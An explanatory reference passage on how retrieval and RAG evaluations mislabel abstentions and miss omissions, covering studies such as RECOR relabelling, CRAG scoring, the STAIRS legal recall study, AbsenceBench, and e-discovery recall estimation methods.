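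They ran four search methods of increasing quality on 858 questions from RECOR, a benchmark of dialogues on subjects such as law, biology and economics. For each question, Phi-4, an open language model, received the dialogue, the reference answer and the top five documents, and rated the documents as supporting the core of the answer fully, partly or not at all.

| Search method | Questions with a gold document in the top five | Results without gold that still held the answer | Precision of "no gold means insufficient" |
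|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, latest question only | 28% | 28% | 0.68 |
| Keywords, with the earlier dialogue | 65% | 45% | 0.44 |
| Keywords, queries expanded by a language model | 77% | 68% | 0.18 |
| The same plus vector search | 82% | 72% | 0.10 |

Precision here is the share of results flagged as insufficient that really were insufficient, excluding results that held part of the answer. For the third method, 133 of the results without gold held the answer and 30 did not, so precision is 30/163, or 0.18. Counting partial answers as insufficient raises the figures, but precision still falls from 0.72 to 0.28.

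One benchmark question is why glucose meters detect glucose but not other sugars. The search returned a document that answers it by explaining that the meter uses an enzyme specific to D-glucose, but the benchmark labels that document irrelevant. The search didn't return the benchmark's gold document, which contains the same passage word for word. Under the shortcut, a model is therefore scored as right if it abstains and wrong if it gives the correct answer.

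Better search makes this more common because when a good search misses the gold document, it has often found another with the same content. With the third method, 41% of these cases depended on a "hard negative", a document the benchmark builders had collected because it resembled the right one and was supposed to lack the answer. Another 19% depended on a gold document for a different question in the same dialogue, 14% on a near copy of the gold document and 13% on another chunk of the same page. A company's finance archive, with its old versions and copied paragraphs, would probably have the same problem.

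Precision fell partly because insufficient results became rarer. The weakest search produced 386 of them and the strongest only 42, so precision would have fallen even if the label's error rates had stayed the same. Kochergin and Konovalov therefore also computed the label's recall minus its false-alarm rate, which doesn't depend on how common insufficient results are. This difference fell from 0.52 to 0.15, so the label also became less informative.

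### Can the judge be trusted?

A lenient judge could produce the same pattern, because strong search methods return documents on the right subject and phi-4 might mistake these for answers. Kochergin and Konovalov tried to rule this out in several ways.

The researchers first looked for labelling errors that could be identified without a judge. Among the results without gold, 1.6% contained a near-verbatim copy of a gold document with the weakest search, and 16.4% with the third method. The label is certainly wrong for these results, but they account for only a small part of the effect. The researchers then gave phi-4 documents retrieved for a different dialogue, and it accepted 4.1% of them as sufficient. A second judge, Qwen3-14B, accepted none. Precision under Qwen3-14B was higher than under phi-4 but fell just as steeply, from 0.84 to 0.21. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled a sample of 250 results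 without being shown which search had produced them or how the benchmark had labelled them, and its labels gave precisions of 0.70 and 0.21. The true precision for the strongest search may therefore be closer to one in five than to phi-4's one in ten.

The most persuasive check, to my mind the closest to what a user cares about, had a small model answer the questions.

 

Qwen3-4B answered 62% to 67% of questions correctly when phi-4 had found the answer in the documents, 23% to 30% when it had not, and 1% with no documents. If phi-4 had merely been counting on-topic text as containing the answer, the first two figures should have been much closer together. The check did not cover the strongest search.

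The individual labels are less certain than the trend. Any two of phi-4, Qwen3-14B and the Claude audit agreed on only 64% to 70% of verdicts. All the judges saw the reference answer, which may have made them too likely to judge that the documents contained it. No person checked the RECOR labels. The organisers of the competition that uses RECOR don't score abstention this way; Kochergin and Konovalov applied the shortcut to RECOR themselves.

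They also repeated the test on MTRAG, a benchmark with human relevance judgments and no hard negatives. Precision fell from 0.72 with the weakest search to 0.50 with the two strongest. This decline was smaller than in the earlier test, but 38% to 40% of the results that the shortcut labeled insufficient still contained the answer with the two strongest searches, compared with 23% with the weakest. The human judgments partly support phi-4's, since it accepted 59% of the passages that annotators had marked relevant and only 8% of those they had rejected.

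The choice of label also affects which detector looks best. On RECOR, under the shortcut, the best detector of insufficient results was always a retrieval score, which measures only how well the documents match the query. This makes sense because the shortcut records whether the search found the gold document, which these scores predict well. Under phi-4's labels, the answering model's own estimate of whether it could answer did best with every search method, although its lead was not statistically significant for the two strongest search methods. Bacellar's predictor and Chen and colleagues' RINSE, described earlier, both relied on annotated passages for their labels, so their measured accuracy might change if someone relabelled the results by content.

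The same doubt applies to part of the RAT study. Von Däniken and colleagues had a language model judge whether the retrieved results were sufficient to answer HotpotQA questions. The model accepted 17% to 19% of the results that lacked a labelled paragraph, and the study counted all of these as errors. Some may have been due to gaps in the labels instead, especially where one of the two labelled paragraphs was enough to answer the question.

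### A zero for every missing answer

*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 4,409 questions on finance, sports, music, films and general subjects, gives 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one, 0 for a missing one and −1 for a wrong one. An answer counts as missing, and scores 0, whether the system responds "I don't know", returns an empty response because of a system error, or asks for the question to be clarified.

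Yang and colleagues supplied up to 50 web pages per question and estimated that these contained the answer for 85% of questions, while the top five pages contained it for about 69%. They wanted some gaps so they could test whether systems would admit to not knowing. But for over 30% of questions, the answer was in the retrieved pages and never reached the model because the prompt had no room for it. A model that abstained scored zero whether the answer had been left out of the prompt or was missing from all the pages.

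This scoring can rank a system with no documents above one that searches. On its own, GPT-4 Turbo answered 33.5% of questions correctly and 13.5% wrongly, and gave no answer to 53.0%. With the web pages and a structured database, it answered 43.6% correctly and 30.1% wrongly, and gave no answer to 26.3%. Its score fell from 20.0 to 13.4, on a scale where 100 is perfect. That ranking may be right if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, but it also depends on there being no penalty for a missing answer. If each missing answer lost about a quarter of a point, the two versions would tie, and with any larger penalty the version with documents would score higher.

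Two commercial systems that Yang and colleagues tested received nearly the same score, 41.5 for ChatGPT Plus and 41.4 for Meta's system, but failed in different ways. ChatGPT Plus left 1.9% of questions unanswered and got 25.0% wrong, while Meta's system left 21.8% unanswered and got 16.0% wrong. The scores don't show how many of Meta's missing answers a better search would have supplied.

Yang and colleagues estimated how often the pages held the answer. They first checked whether the search had returned the page the answer came from. If it had not, they had a language model judge whether the pages were sufficient. The same labels could be used to roughly separate the zeros by cause.

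### "Unanswerable" questions with answers

Some benchmarks label a question unanswerable even if the answer is in a document the annotators didn't see. For Natural Questions and TyDi QA, a similar dataset in 11 languages, annotators received a question and a single Wikipedia article and marked the question unanswerable if no paragraph in the article answered it. About half of the training questions in Natural Questions and 60% in TyDi QA got that label.

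Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, took 800 of these questions and looked for answers elsewhere. In the five TyDi QA languages they examined, between 50% (Russian) and 74% (Telugu) were factual questions that the dataset had paired with the wrong source. In Natural Questions the figure was 25%. One Japanese question asked how old the American football coach Vince Lombardi was when he died. The dataset paired it with an article about a voice actor who had played a character named Vincent. Japanese Wikipedia's article on Lombardi gives the answer, 57.

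Asai and Choi call all of these "retrieval misses", but their term is broader than in the rest of this reference because it includes answers that Wikipedia doesn't contain. Of the 200 answers they list for TyDi QA, 110 were in other Wikipedia articles, 46 were in tables or information boxes that the dataset's creators had removed from the article, and 44 were on other websites. If the collection is Wikipedia, 156 of the 200 (78%) were therefore omissions and 44 were true absences. In Natural Questions, by contrast, about three quarters of the answers were outside Wikipedia.

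The annotators were right to label the question unanswerable, since the article they had did not answer it. The label becomes wrong when someone reuses it to test a system that searches all of Wikipedia. The benchmark then penalises a system that finds the Lombardi article and answers "57", and credits a system that misses the article and abstains. Kochergin and Konovalov mention a similar case from a 2026 competition, in which 27 systems retrieved relevant passages for a question that the organisers had classed as unanswerable.

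### What a score would have to report

To count a missed document as an error, an evaluator must know, for each abstention, whether the collection holds an answer and whether the retrieved text was sufficient. These two facts give three cases, shown here with the abstentions from the Natural Questions example.

| Situation when the model abstained | Was the model right? | Did the system serve the user? | Abstentions per 1,000 questions |
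|---|---|---|---|
| True absence | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Retrieval miss | Yes | No | 335 |
| Sufficient context retrieved | No | No | 21 |

Generator success corresponds to the second column, but users care about the third. The two columns differ only for retrieval misses, so a report that merges the first two rows can make a system with poor search look careful. Each row also needs its own rate, such as the share of true absences on which the system abstained. The first row has a zero because the test included no true absences, so it doesn't show how well Qwen3.5 handles them.

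Evaluators usually have to construct a test deliberately to know whether the collection contains the answer. Chandradevan and colleagues deleted the supporting passages, and the comparison of commercial products used 18 canaries. Deletion fails if the search misses other copies of the answer, so incomplete judgments can spoil this step too. In a working collection, the evaluator would have to estimate the share of misses by sampling.

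Someone has to read the retrieved passages to establish the second fact, and von Däniken and colleagues' results suggest that this is a good use of a limited budget. When they started with 100 fully labelled HotpotQA questions, extra labels for retrieval success improved the estimate of generator success much more than extra labels for correct answers. Automated labels were a poor substitute, since adding 5,000 of them to 200 human-labelled questions narrowed the 95% interval for generator success only from 9.4 to 8.0 percentage points.

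Even with all three rows, the report would cover only abstentions. An answer that matches the reference but lacks a material fact still counts as correct. In the RAT experiments, the model had to reply with a single word, name or number, so a reply could earn full marks even if the paragraphs the search retrieved or missed contained much more relevant information.

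## Why are omissions harder to notice than false statements?

Suppose the company's document system tells the employee to keep her receipts for five years and cites page 12 of the finance manual. She can open page 12, see that the correct period is seven years, and report the error. Now suppose the system correctly tells her seven years but leaves out a separate travel policy's requirement to send receipts from trips abroad to the tax department within a month. The answer matches page 12 and gives no sign of the travel policy, so she will discover the omission only if she looks for a rule she has no reason to expect.

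### What a perfect reviewer could not settle

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), who are not the group that built RINSE, make this asymmetry precise in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. They imagine a reviewer checking a list who can always tell whether an item she considers belongs there. She can expose any wrong item with a single check, because the list names it. But she can't establish that nothing is missing, because she has time to consider only some of the items outside the list and doesn't know how many items a complete list would have.

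Suppose a system searches 10,000 documents and finds three retention rules, each in its own document. In one version of the collection, those are the only rules. In another, the travel policy contains a fourth. A reviewer who checks the three rules gets the same results in both versions. To tell the versions apart, she has to find the travel policy among the other 9,997 documents, which the search failed to do. The gate has the same problem in the earlier example, where two collections return the same ten chunks.

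A reviewer can't certify that an answer is complete by examining only the answer, however good her judgement. She can still come across the travel policy by luck or remember it from experience. If the manual's introduction mentions four retention rules, she knows that one is missing, though not what it requires.

### Eight clinicians

This matters in medicine, where doctors increasingly use tools that search a patient's record and summarise what they find. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors of such tools into two kinds. A precision error is a claim that the patient's data don't support, which includes hallucinations. A recall error is important information that is in the record but missing from the output, such as a diagnosis, a medication or the latest laboratory result.

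The usual remedy for precision errors is to link each claim to the note it came from. Roberts and colleagues concede that few users follow the links, but a clinician who does can determine whether the note supports the claim. They see no equivalent for recall errors. The only complete remedy is to read the patient's whole record, which is the work the tool is meant to spare the clinician.

The lead author has been interviewing clinicians for a separate study. All eight interviewed so far raised hallucinations as a concern, but none had seriously considered recall errors until asked. All eight then agreed that recall errors were also a significant concern. Eight people are too few to show how common this oversight is among doctors, and the interviews measure awareness rather than harm. Roberts and colleagues know of no large study of harm, and they point out that one would be hard to conduct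 because it would have to measure recall.

They also expect the imbalance to grow, which is plausible but not established. Language models are improving quickly, which should reduce hallucinations, while search methods have changed less. They acknowledge that longer inputs should help, since a model that can take in more of the record depends less on the search. This is supported by Weller and colleagues' experiment, in which a language model answered every question once it had all 46 profiles. But patients' records are growing too, and a model can leave out a fact even when the search has found it.

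### The lawyers who thought they had 75%

The best evidence that experts can overlook omissions on a large scale comes from *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985), which tested STAIRS, an IBM product that searched for words and combinations of words. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, which a company had assembled to defend itself in a lawsuit. The suit concerned the construction of San Francisco's BART railway and was worth $237 million, according to *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996).

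Two lawyers who had led the defence wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into queries. The lawyers read the results, marked each document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and asked for further searches as often as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it was satisfactory, meaning the lawyer believed it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. The lawyers had set 75% as the minimum they needed to defend the case.

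Blair and Maron calculated recall for 40 of the 51 requests. Average recall was 20%, and only one search reached 75%. Most of the documents the lawyers received were relevant, with an average precision of 79%. In nine searches every retrieved document was relevant, yet recall ranged from 2.8% to 18.9%. The search with 2.8% recall missed about 35 relevant documents for each one it found.

Blair (1986), in *Full Text Retrieval*, broke the results down by importance:

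| Documents counted as relevant | Recall the lawyers required | Measured recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital, satisfactory or marginal | 75% | 20.0% | 79.0% |
| Vital or satisfactory | – | 25.3% | 56.6% |
| Vital only | 100% | 48.2% | 18.2% |

The system did better on the vital documents but still missed about half of them. That figure excludes 13 requests for which nobody found a vital document, either in the results or in the samples of missed material. If each of those requests had at least one vital document, recall for vital documents would fall to 32.6%.

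### How the researchers found the missing documents

To calculate recall, the researchers had to estimate how many relevant documents the lawyers had missed. They could not read the whole collection, and they found no missed documents in a random sample of it. Blair explains that a typical request had 100 to 200 relevant documents, or at most 0.5% of the collection.

They therefore looked where missed documents were most likely to be. Suppose a query required four terms, A, B, C and D. A document containing A, B and C but not D would not appear in the results, though it might well be about the same subject. Leaving out one, two or three of the four terms gives 2⁴ − 2 = 14 such groups of documents, none of which overlap with each other or with the original results. The researchers also added synonyms to widen the groups. They drew random samples from them and sent these to the lawyers, who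 did not know that the documents came from outside their own searches. (This resembles stratified sampling, except that no sample covered the rest of the collection.)

Blair and Maron used the samples to estimate how many relevant documents the lawyers had missed, then added the number of relevant documents retrieved to get the total. With 30 retrieved and an estimated 120 missed, for example, recall is 30/150, or 20%. This recall estimate is an upper limit because it leaves out relevant documents outside the sampled groups. Blair and Maron thought they might have found fewer than half of the missed documents. If the true number missed in the example were 240, recall would be 30/270, or 11%.

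The study took six months, involved eight people, and cost almost half a million dollars, or about $12,000 for each of the 40 recall figures. Measuring precision required only the lawyers' marks on documents they had already read.

### Why the lawyers did not notice

The lawyers judged documents carefully, giving almost exactly the same marks when the researchers sent them the same documents again weeks later. But recognising an important document is much easier than recalling every document that ought to be there, and nobody could remember 350,000 pages.

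Blair tested whether the lawyers had simply mistaken precision for recall, taking a set of mostly relevant documents as proof of a complete one, and found that explanation too simple. The lawyers sometimes asked for more searching when more than 75% of the first results were relevant, and sometimes accepted a search after its precision had fallen sharply. The searches they accepted without revision had an average precision of 85%, not significantly different from the overall 79%. Leaving the typing to paralegals was not the problem either. When a lawyer repeated five of the searches at the terminal, average recall was 15.2% against the paralegals' 10.7%, a difference that could easily be chance.

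Blair later favoured an explanation from the information scientist Don Swanson, who in 1960 described a "fallacy of abundance", the mistaken impression that little remains hidden when a search finds a lot on a subject. In a large collection, almost any sensible query returns something useful.

The search was also more likely to miss one side's documents. The lawyers wanted everything about a certain accident, and their queries used that word along with the relevant names. People who wrote critically about the event called it an accident, but those involved in it, and perhaps to blame, wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", or referred to "the subject of your last letter". Their words might matter most to the case, yet a lawyer reading the results would have had no sign that their account was thin.

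In another search, for documents on "trap correction", Blair and Maron found that some writers called it the "wire warp" and others the "shunt correction system". The inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and people in a city that had tested it called it the "air truck". They spent more than 40 hours following this trail and ran out of time before reaching the end.

### Is 20% a bad result?

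The computer scientist Gerard Salton thought the STAIRS study proved much less than it claimed. In *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (1986), he argued that 20% recall with about 75% precision was typical of working systems, and even good. He compared STAIRS with Medlars, a medical search service whose staff indexed over 700,000 documents by hand. Medlars searches averaged 58% recall and 50% precision. Its narrowest searches had 19% recall and 80% precision, almost the same as STAIRS. Its broadest reached 89% recall, but a user then had to look through 500 to 600 items to find about 130 relevant ones. Salton wrote that most people prefer a short list of good results.

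Salton also objected that Blair and Maron recommended manual indexing without having tested it. In a NASA test on 44,000 documents, a search of titles and abstracts in ordinary language had 78% recall, compared with 56% for manual indexing.

Blair had already questioned the recall figures from older tests of this kind. Swanson had argued that the Medlars evaluation used biased methods and that another classic test, Cranfield II, might have missed about 90% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron replied to Salton directly in *Full-text information retrieval* (1990), and in 1996 Blair pointed out that in all such studies, the less effort an evaluator puts into looking for missed documents, the better the system appears. In the example with 30 retrieved documents, an evaluator who finds 120 missed documents reports a recall of 20%, while one who gives up after finding 10 reports 75%.

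Salton was right that the STAIRS study could not show that manual indexing was better. But he accepted the measured recall, agreed that these lawyers needed more, and did not dispute that they believed they had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. If 20% recall was normal, many other users were probably also missing most of the relevant documents without knowing it. The 20% figure should not be applied to modern systems, because STAIRS matched exact words and relied on users to think of synonyms. The lawyers' misplaced confidence depended less on the technology, since a reader of vector-search results also sees only what the search returned.

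### Can a language model spot the gap?

An organisation without six months of expert time might ask a language model to look for omissions. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested the easiest version of this task in *AbsenceBench*. They gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers deleted, and asked what was missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. In one example, the original sequence ran 117, 121, 125, 129 and the copy lacked 121.

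Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best model at finding deleted lines, with an average F1 score of 71.2%. F1 combines recall and precision, and a perfect score is 100%. When foreign lines were inserted into poems and code instead, three models found them with scores of about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. Their scores for deletions were about 57 points lower on average. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing.

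Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each part of a text to the others. A model can attend to an inserted line but not to a deleted one. In support, they found that marking each gap with a placeholder improved scores by 35.7% on average. The models date from early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The contrast between insertions and deletions is more informative, because every model was given the complete original. A person checking a document system's answer has no such original to compare it with.

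*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) points out that placeholders can't help someone evaluating an AI-written clinical note, because she would already have to know where the gap is to insert one. In that study, a panel checking possible errors upheld 32.2% of the alleged wrong doses and 24.6% of the alleged fabrications, but only 6.1% of the alleged omissions. The low figure for omissions could mean that they were false alarms or that they were hard to confirm.

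### An experiment with answer keys

Chen and colleagues measured both kinds of error under the same conditions. Their experiment used answer keys, the lists of acceptable answers used to mark tests, and involved no document search. Each of the 240 keys listed the words that share a given meaning according to WordNet, a dictionary database. The researchers left one copy of each key intact, added two wrong words to another, and deleted two valid words from a third. They then asked models to correct the keys.

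| Reviewing model | Added words caught | Deleted words recovered | Unsupported words added to each intact key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The largest model found many more omissions, mainly because it added more words. If it added unsupported words to the damaged keys at the same rate as to the intact ones, it proposed about seven of them for every deleted word it recovered. The ratio for the 14B model, calculated the same way, is about four. Some of these "unsupported" words may be real synonyms that WordNet lacks. Incomplete relevance judgments cause the same problem in search benchmarks.

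To rule out that explanation, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with keys that were certain to be complete before errors were planted. The reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, saw a list of 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a key meant to list every word that fits. It caught 94% of the wrongly added words and recovered 64% of the deleted ones. But it also removed words from 64% of the intact keys and added words to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 30 percentage points for added words and 9 for deleted ones, and the 9 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The subtraction is severe on both kinds of error, because any needless change counts against the model, while only fixing a planted error counts in its favour.

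The model could have avoided this failure by checking the 15 words one by one. When the researchers had GPT-5.1 write such keys from scratch, letting it reason first raised its F1 score from 0.67 to 0.98. The impossibility argument about the perfect reviewer doesn't apply to a short list that the model can see in full, but in practice it does apply to a collection of 40,000 documents, where reasoning longer about the answer doesn't retrieve the missing document. Roberts and colleagues quote the researcher Soboroff on this point: "retrieval and evaluation are the same problem". A model that could reliably name what a search had missed could have done the search itself.

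### How review can make omissions worse

If reviewers mostly catch false items, repeated review will shift the balance of errors toward omissions. Chen and colleagues describe each round as removing wrong items without adding missing ones, so precision rises and recall stays the same. In 43,227 items from a working system that wrote its own answer keys, omissions outnumbered wrong inclusions by ten to one. A model judged what was missing, so this ratio is weaker evidence than the planted errors.

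Review results could mislead the operator of a retrieval gate in a similar way. Suppose 40 of a system's answers contain a false statement and another 40 lack a material fact. A reviewer who caught 86% of the false statements and 15% of the omissions, the same rates as the 14B model with its answer keys, would report 34 false statements and 6 omissions. The operator would conclude that false statements were nearly six times as common and might tighten the gate. That would reduce false statements and increase omissions, and the next review would seem to confirm that the change had worked.

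### When the reader knows what to expect

Omissions are easier to find when the reader knows in advance what an answer should contain. In *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026) had the model Llama 3.3 answer 2,075 synthetic questions about mental health. Three annotators checked each answer for false clinical content and for missing guidance that the question called for, and senior experts settled disagreements. Omissions appeared in 13.2% of the answers and hallucinations in 6.5%.

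On questions about crisis and suicide, 59 of 163 answers (36.2%) had an omission, while only 7 (4.3%) had a hallucination. A reviewer who checked only for false statements would have ranked this among the safer subjects. The two rates were much closer for questions about particular medicines, at 13.2% for omissions and 10.9% for hallucinations.

The model did not search any documents, so these rates don't measure retrieval misses, and a different model might do better. The annotators could count omissions because they had a standard to apply. For example, an answer to someone considering suicide should mention crisis resources whether or not the person asks, so it is easy to notice when they are missing. But much of what people want from a document system is material they don't know about, so they have no checklist to compare the answer against.

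### Is "nothing found" easier to act on?

An explicit "nothing found" may do less harm than a fluent but incomplete answer, because it prompts the user to try again. The STAIRS study offers some support. Blair mentions that some of the first queries returned no relevant documents, yet all 40 searches with a recall figure ended with at least some relevant documents, so the searchers apparently kept going after an empty result. They stopped once the results looked good, although on average they had found at most a fifth of the documents they wanted.

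But they knew that every document in the collection had some bearing on the lawsuit, so an empty result plainly meant the search had failed. An employee who asks whether there is a rule on receipts doesn't know whether one exists, and may read "nothing found" as "there is no rule". That false belief is as hard to check as an omission, because only the missing document could refute it.

The wording of the refusal probably matters too. In an experiment by Chandradevan and colleagues, one search agent gave up sooner when the refusal mentioned answering "unknown" as an option. Neither that experiment nor the STAIRS study observed how ordinary users respond to "nothing found". An explicit abstention helps more if users have their own reason to think an answer exists. A doctor who remembers a patient's reaction to penicillin will search again if the system finds no allergies, but a doctor meeting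 the patient for the first time may write the prescription.

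## How can recall be estimated when nobody knows every relevant document?

The STAIRS researchers needed six months and almost half a million dollars to learn that a set of searches had missed most of the relevant documents. Lawyers now estimate recall far more cheaply. They have to, because in the United States and some other countries each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents the other side requests. When the documents are electronic, lawyers call this e-discovery.

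Oard and Webber (2013), in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, describe an imbalance between the two sides in legal discovery. The requesting side must write its request without seeing the files. The other side then searches its own files, although what it finds may damage its case. The requesting side receives the results but cannot read what the search missed. An employee whose document system returns "nothing found" is in a similar position, though nobody is working against her.

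Choosing between two search engines only requires knowing which finds more relevant documents, but a court deciding whether a particular search was good enough needs an estimate of its recall. That recall need not be 100%. Grossman and Cormack (2011) point out in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* that one federal rule treats an incomplete response as a failure to respond, while another requires courts to limit discovery whose burden outweighs its likely benefit.

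Few companies can pay people to read everything. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) reports that a reviewer gets through about 300 documents a day, so one person would need nine years to read a million. The usual solution is technology-assisted review, in which software scores every document and reviewers read the highest-scoring ones, marking each as relevant or not. The software learns from their marks and scores the rest again. The reviewers stop when they are finding few relevant documents. This leaves three groups of documents: those the reviewers marked relevant, those they read and rejected, and the discard pile, which nobody read because the software scored it too low.

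### Three ways to estimate recall

The direct method draws a random sample from the whole collection. Somebody judges every document in the sample, and the estimate is

recall ≈ relevant sample documents that the review had found ÷ all relevant sample documents.

If the sample contains 400 relevant documents and the review found 300 of them, recall is about 75%. Dimm's *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* (2017) gives a margin of error of about five percentage points either way for a sample of this size, with 95% confidence.

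The elusion test samples only the discard pile. Let F be the number of documents that reviewers marked relevant, D the number in the discard pile, and e the elusion rate, the share of the pile that is relevant. Then

recall ≈ F ÷ (F + eD).

This formula assumes that every document the reviewers marked relevant really is, and it leaves out the relevant documents that they read and wrongly rejected. A stratified sample corrects both faults by drawing separately from all three groups. If the groups contain N₁, N₂ and N₃ documents, and shares p₁, p₂ and p₃ of their samples prove relevant, then

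recall ≈ p₁N₁ ÷ (p₁N₁ + p₂N₂ + p₃N₃).

The choice of formula can greatly affect the recall estimate. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article on the site of ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an invented example with 5,000,000 documents. Its author, Douglas Forrest, is a consultant to plaintiffs' lawyers, usually the side that wants more documents.

| | Marked relevant | Read and rejected | Discard pile |
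|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sampled | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

The elusion test uses only the last column and the 250,000 documents marked relevant. It gives 250,000/330,000, or 76%. The stratified estimate is 225,000/605,000, or 37%. (The article's table prints the total as 530,000, but the three groups add up to 605,000, the figure its own calculation uses.)

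Nearly all of the difference comes from the 300,000 relevant documents that reviewers rejected. Correcting only for the documents they wrongly accepted would reduce the estimate from 76% to 74%. A larger sample of the discard pile would not correct this error. The elusion estimate of 76% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 82%, well above 37%, because the interval accounts for chance in sampling but not for mistakes in the review.

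The example is extreme because its reviewers rejected 57% of the relevant documents they read (300,000 of 525,000). With competent reviewers the two estimates would be much closer, so the size of the problem depends on how often real reviewers reject relevant documents.

### When relevant documents are rare

Even with perfect reviewers, a clean elusion test can leave room for a large loss. Suppose a lawyer reads 2,000 documents from the discard pile of 4,000,000 and none is relevant. If a share e of the pile is relevant, the probability of that result is

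(1 − e)^2,000,

which is 5% when e is about 0.15%. She can therefore be 95% confident that the elusion rate is no higher than 0.15%. That sounds negligible, but 0.15% of 4,000,000 is 6,000 documents.

If the review found 250,000 relevant documents and missed up to 6,000, recall is at least about 98%. If it found only 8,000, recall could be as low as 8,000/14,000, or 57%, even though the lawyer's sample is the same. To be equally confident of at least 80% recall in the second case, she would need to show that the pile holds no more than 2,000 relevant documents, which takes a sample of about 6,000 with no relevant documents in it.

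Lawyers have sometimes chosen their sample size without this calculation. A sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate an elusion rate to within two percentage points at 95% confidence, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on that number in e-discovery. In a collection of 4,000,000 documents, two percentage points is 80,000 documents. The margin narrows when the sample contains few relevant documents, but as the 8,000-document case shows, the estimate of recall can still be very uncertain.

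The direct method also requires more reading as relevant documents become rarer. Finding 400 relevant documents by random sampling means reading about 400/ρ documents, where ρ is the prevalence, the share of the whole collection that is relevant. That is 4,000 documents at a prevalence of 10% and 40,000 at 1%. In a collection of about 4,000,000 documents with 14,000 relevant ones, it is about 115,000.

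Dimm examines two shortcuts that lawyers have tried. One estimates the numerator and denominator of recall separately, from about 385 random documents each. If 1% of documents are relevant, such a sample contains only about four relevant ones, and Dimm cites simulations in which the recall estimates were off by 25 percentage points or more.

The other shortcut is to accept the review only if a sample of the discard pile contains no relevant documents at all. When relevant documents are rare, the elusion rate is roughly ρ(1 − R), where R is recall. Suppose the lawyers want no more than a 2.5% chance of accepting a review with 70% recall. The sample size n then has to satisfy

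(1 − 0.3ρ)^n = 0.025,

which gives n ≈ 12/ρ, or about 1,200 documents at a prevalence of 1% instead of 40,000.

The test saves effort, but it fails many good reviews. By Dimm's formula, a review with 90% recall would fail about 71% of the time, and a review needs more than 94% recall to be more likely to pass than fail. The lawyers can't draw another sample after a failure, because repeating the test until it succeeds would let bad reviews through. One borderline document can also decide the outcome, and a lawyer who knows that the whole sample comes from the discard pile may be inclined to call that document irrelevant.

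### A test that can stop early

Dimm proposes a test in stages. The lawyers sample the whole collection at random, as in the direct method, and count how many of the relevant documents in the sample the review had found. If the first 25 relevant documents give a clear result, they stop. Otherwise they enlarge the sample. These are the limits for a test meant to separate reviews with more than 75% recall from those with less:

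| Relevant documents sampled so far | Reject if the review had found | Accept if the review had found |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14 or fewer | 24 or more |
| 50 | 32 or fewer | 43 or more |
| 100 | 69 or fewer | 82 or more |
| 200 | 145 or fewer | 156 or more |
| 400 | 300 or fewer | 301 or more |

Checking a growing sample several times makes a bad review more likely to pass by chance. Dimm therefore calculated the limits for all five stages together, so that the lawyers have at most a 2.5% chance overall of accepting a review with less than 70% recall, and at most a 2.5% chance of rejecting one with more than 80%.

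The amount of reading depends on the review's true recall. At 90% recall, the test needs about 50 relevant documents on average, which means reading about 5,000 documents if 1% of documents are relevant. At 75%, right at the dividing line, it needs about 272 relevant documents, which means reading about 27,000. A company that searches more thoroughly therefore recovers some of the expense, because proving the result takes less reading.

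The staged test gives a verdict, not a precise estimate of recall, and the number of documents to read still scales with 1/ρ. In the collection with 14,000 relevant documents among 4,000,000, even the first stage would require reading about 7,000 documents.

### How elusion tests compare with blind review

O'Halloran and colleagues compared the methods in an Irish lawsuit worth about a billion dollars over a failed insurance company's accounts. They took 169,000 documents from the case and grouped the opposing side's 55 requests into ten. Ten barristers reviewed the documents for each request twice, once with a tool developed by two of the researchers, Grossman and Cormack, and once with a leading commercial tool. The barristers stopped when fewer than 5% of the documents were relevant in three successive batches of 200.

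An independent reviewer then judged a sample that included both accepted and rejected documents, without seeing the barristers' decisions. For the commercial tool, the researchers also ran the elusion test that its provider recommends. They called the resulting estimates "inconsistent and improbably high". ACEDS lists five of the comparisons:

| Recall by blind sampling | Recall by elusion test |
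|---|---|
| 24% | 40% |
| 42% | 67% |
| 55% | 91% |
| 65% | 94% |
| 69% | 89% |

If the blind sample is right, the elusion test's recall estimates were 16 to 36 points too high. Because the error varied, lawyers couldn't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. The test also doesn't rank the reviews reliably. Its estimate was 91% for a review with 55% recall in the blind sample, and 89% for one with 69%.

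Grossman and Cormack had an interest in the outcome because they were comparing their own tool with a commercial one, and theirs did better on every measure. Their interest matters less for the table, which compares two ways of measuring the same reviews. But Forrest may have picked the comparisons with the largest gaps.

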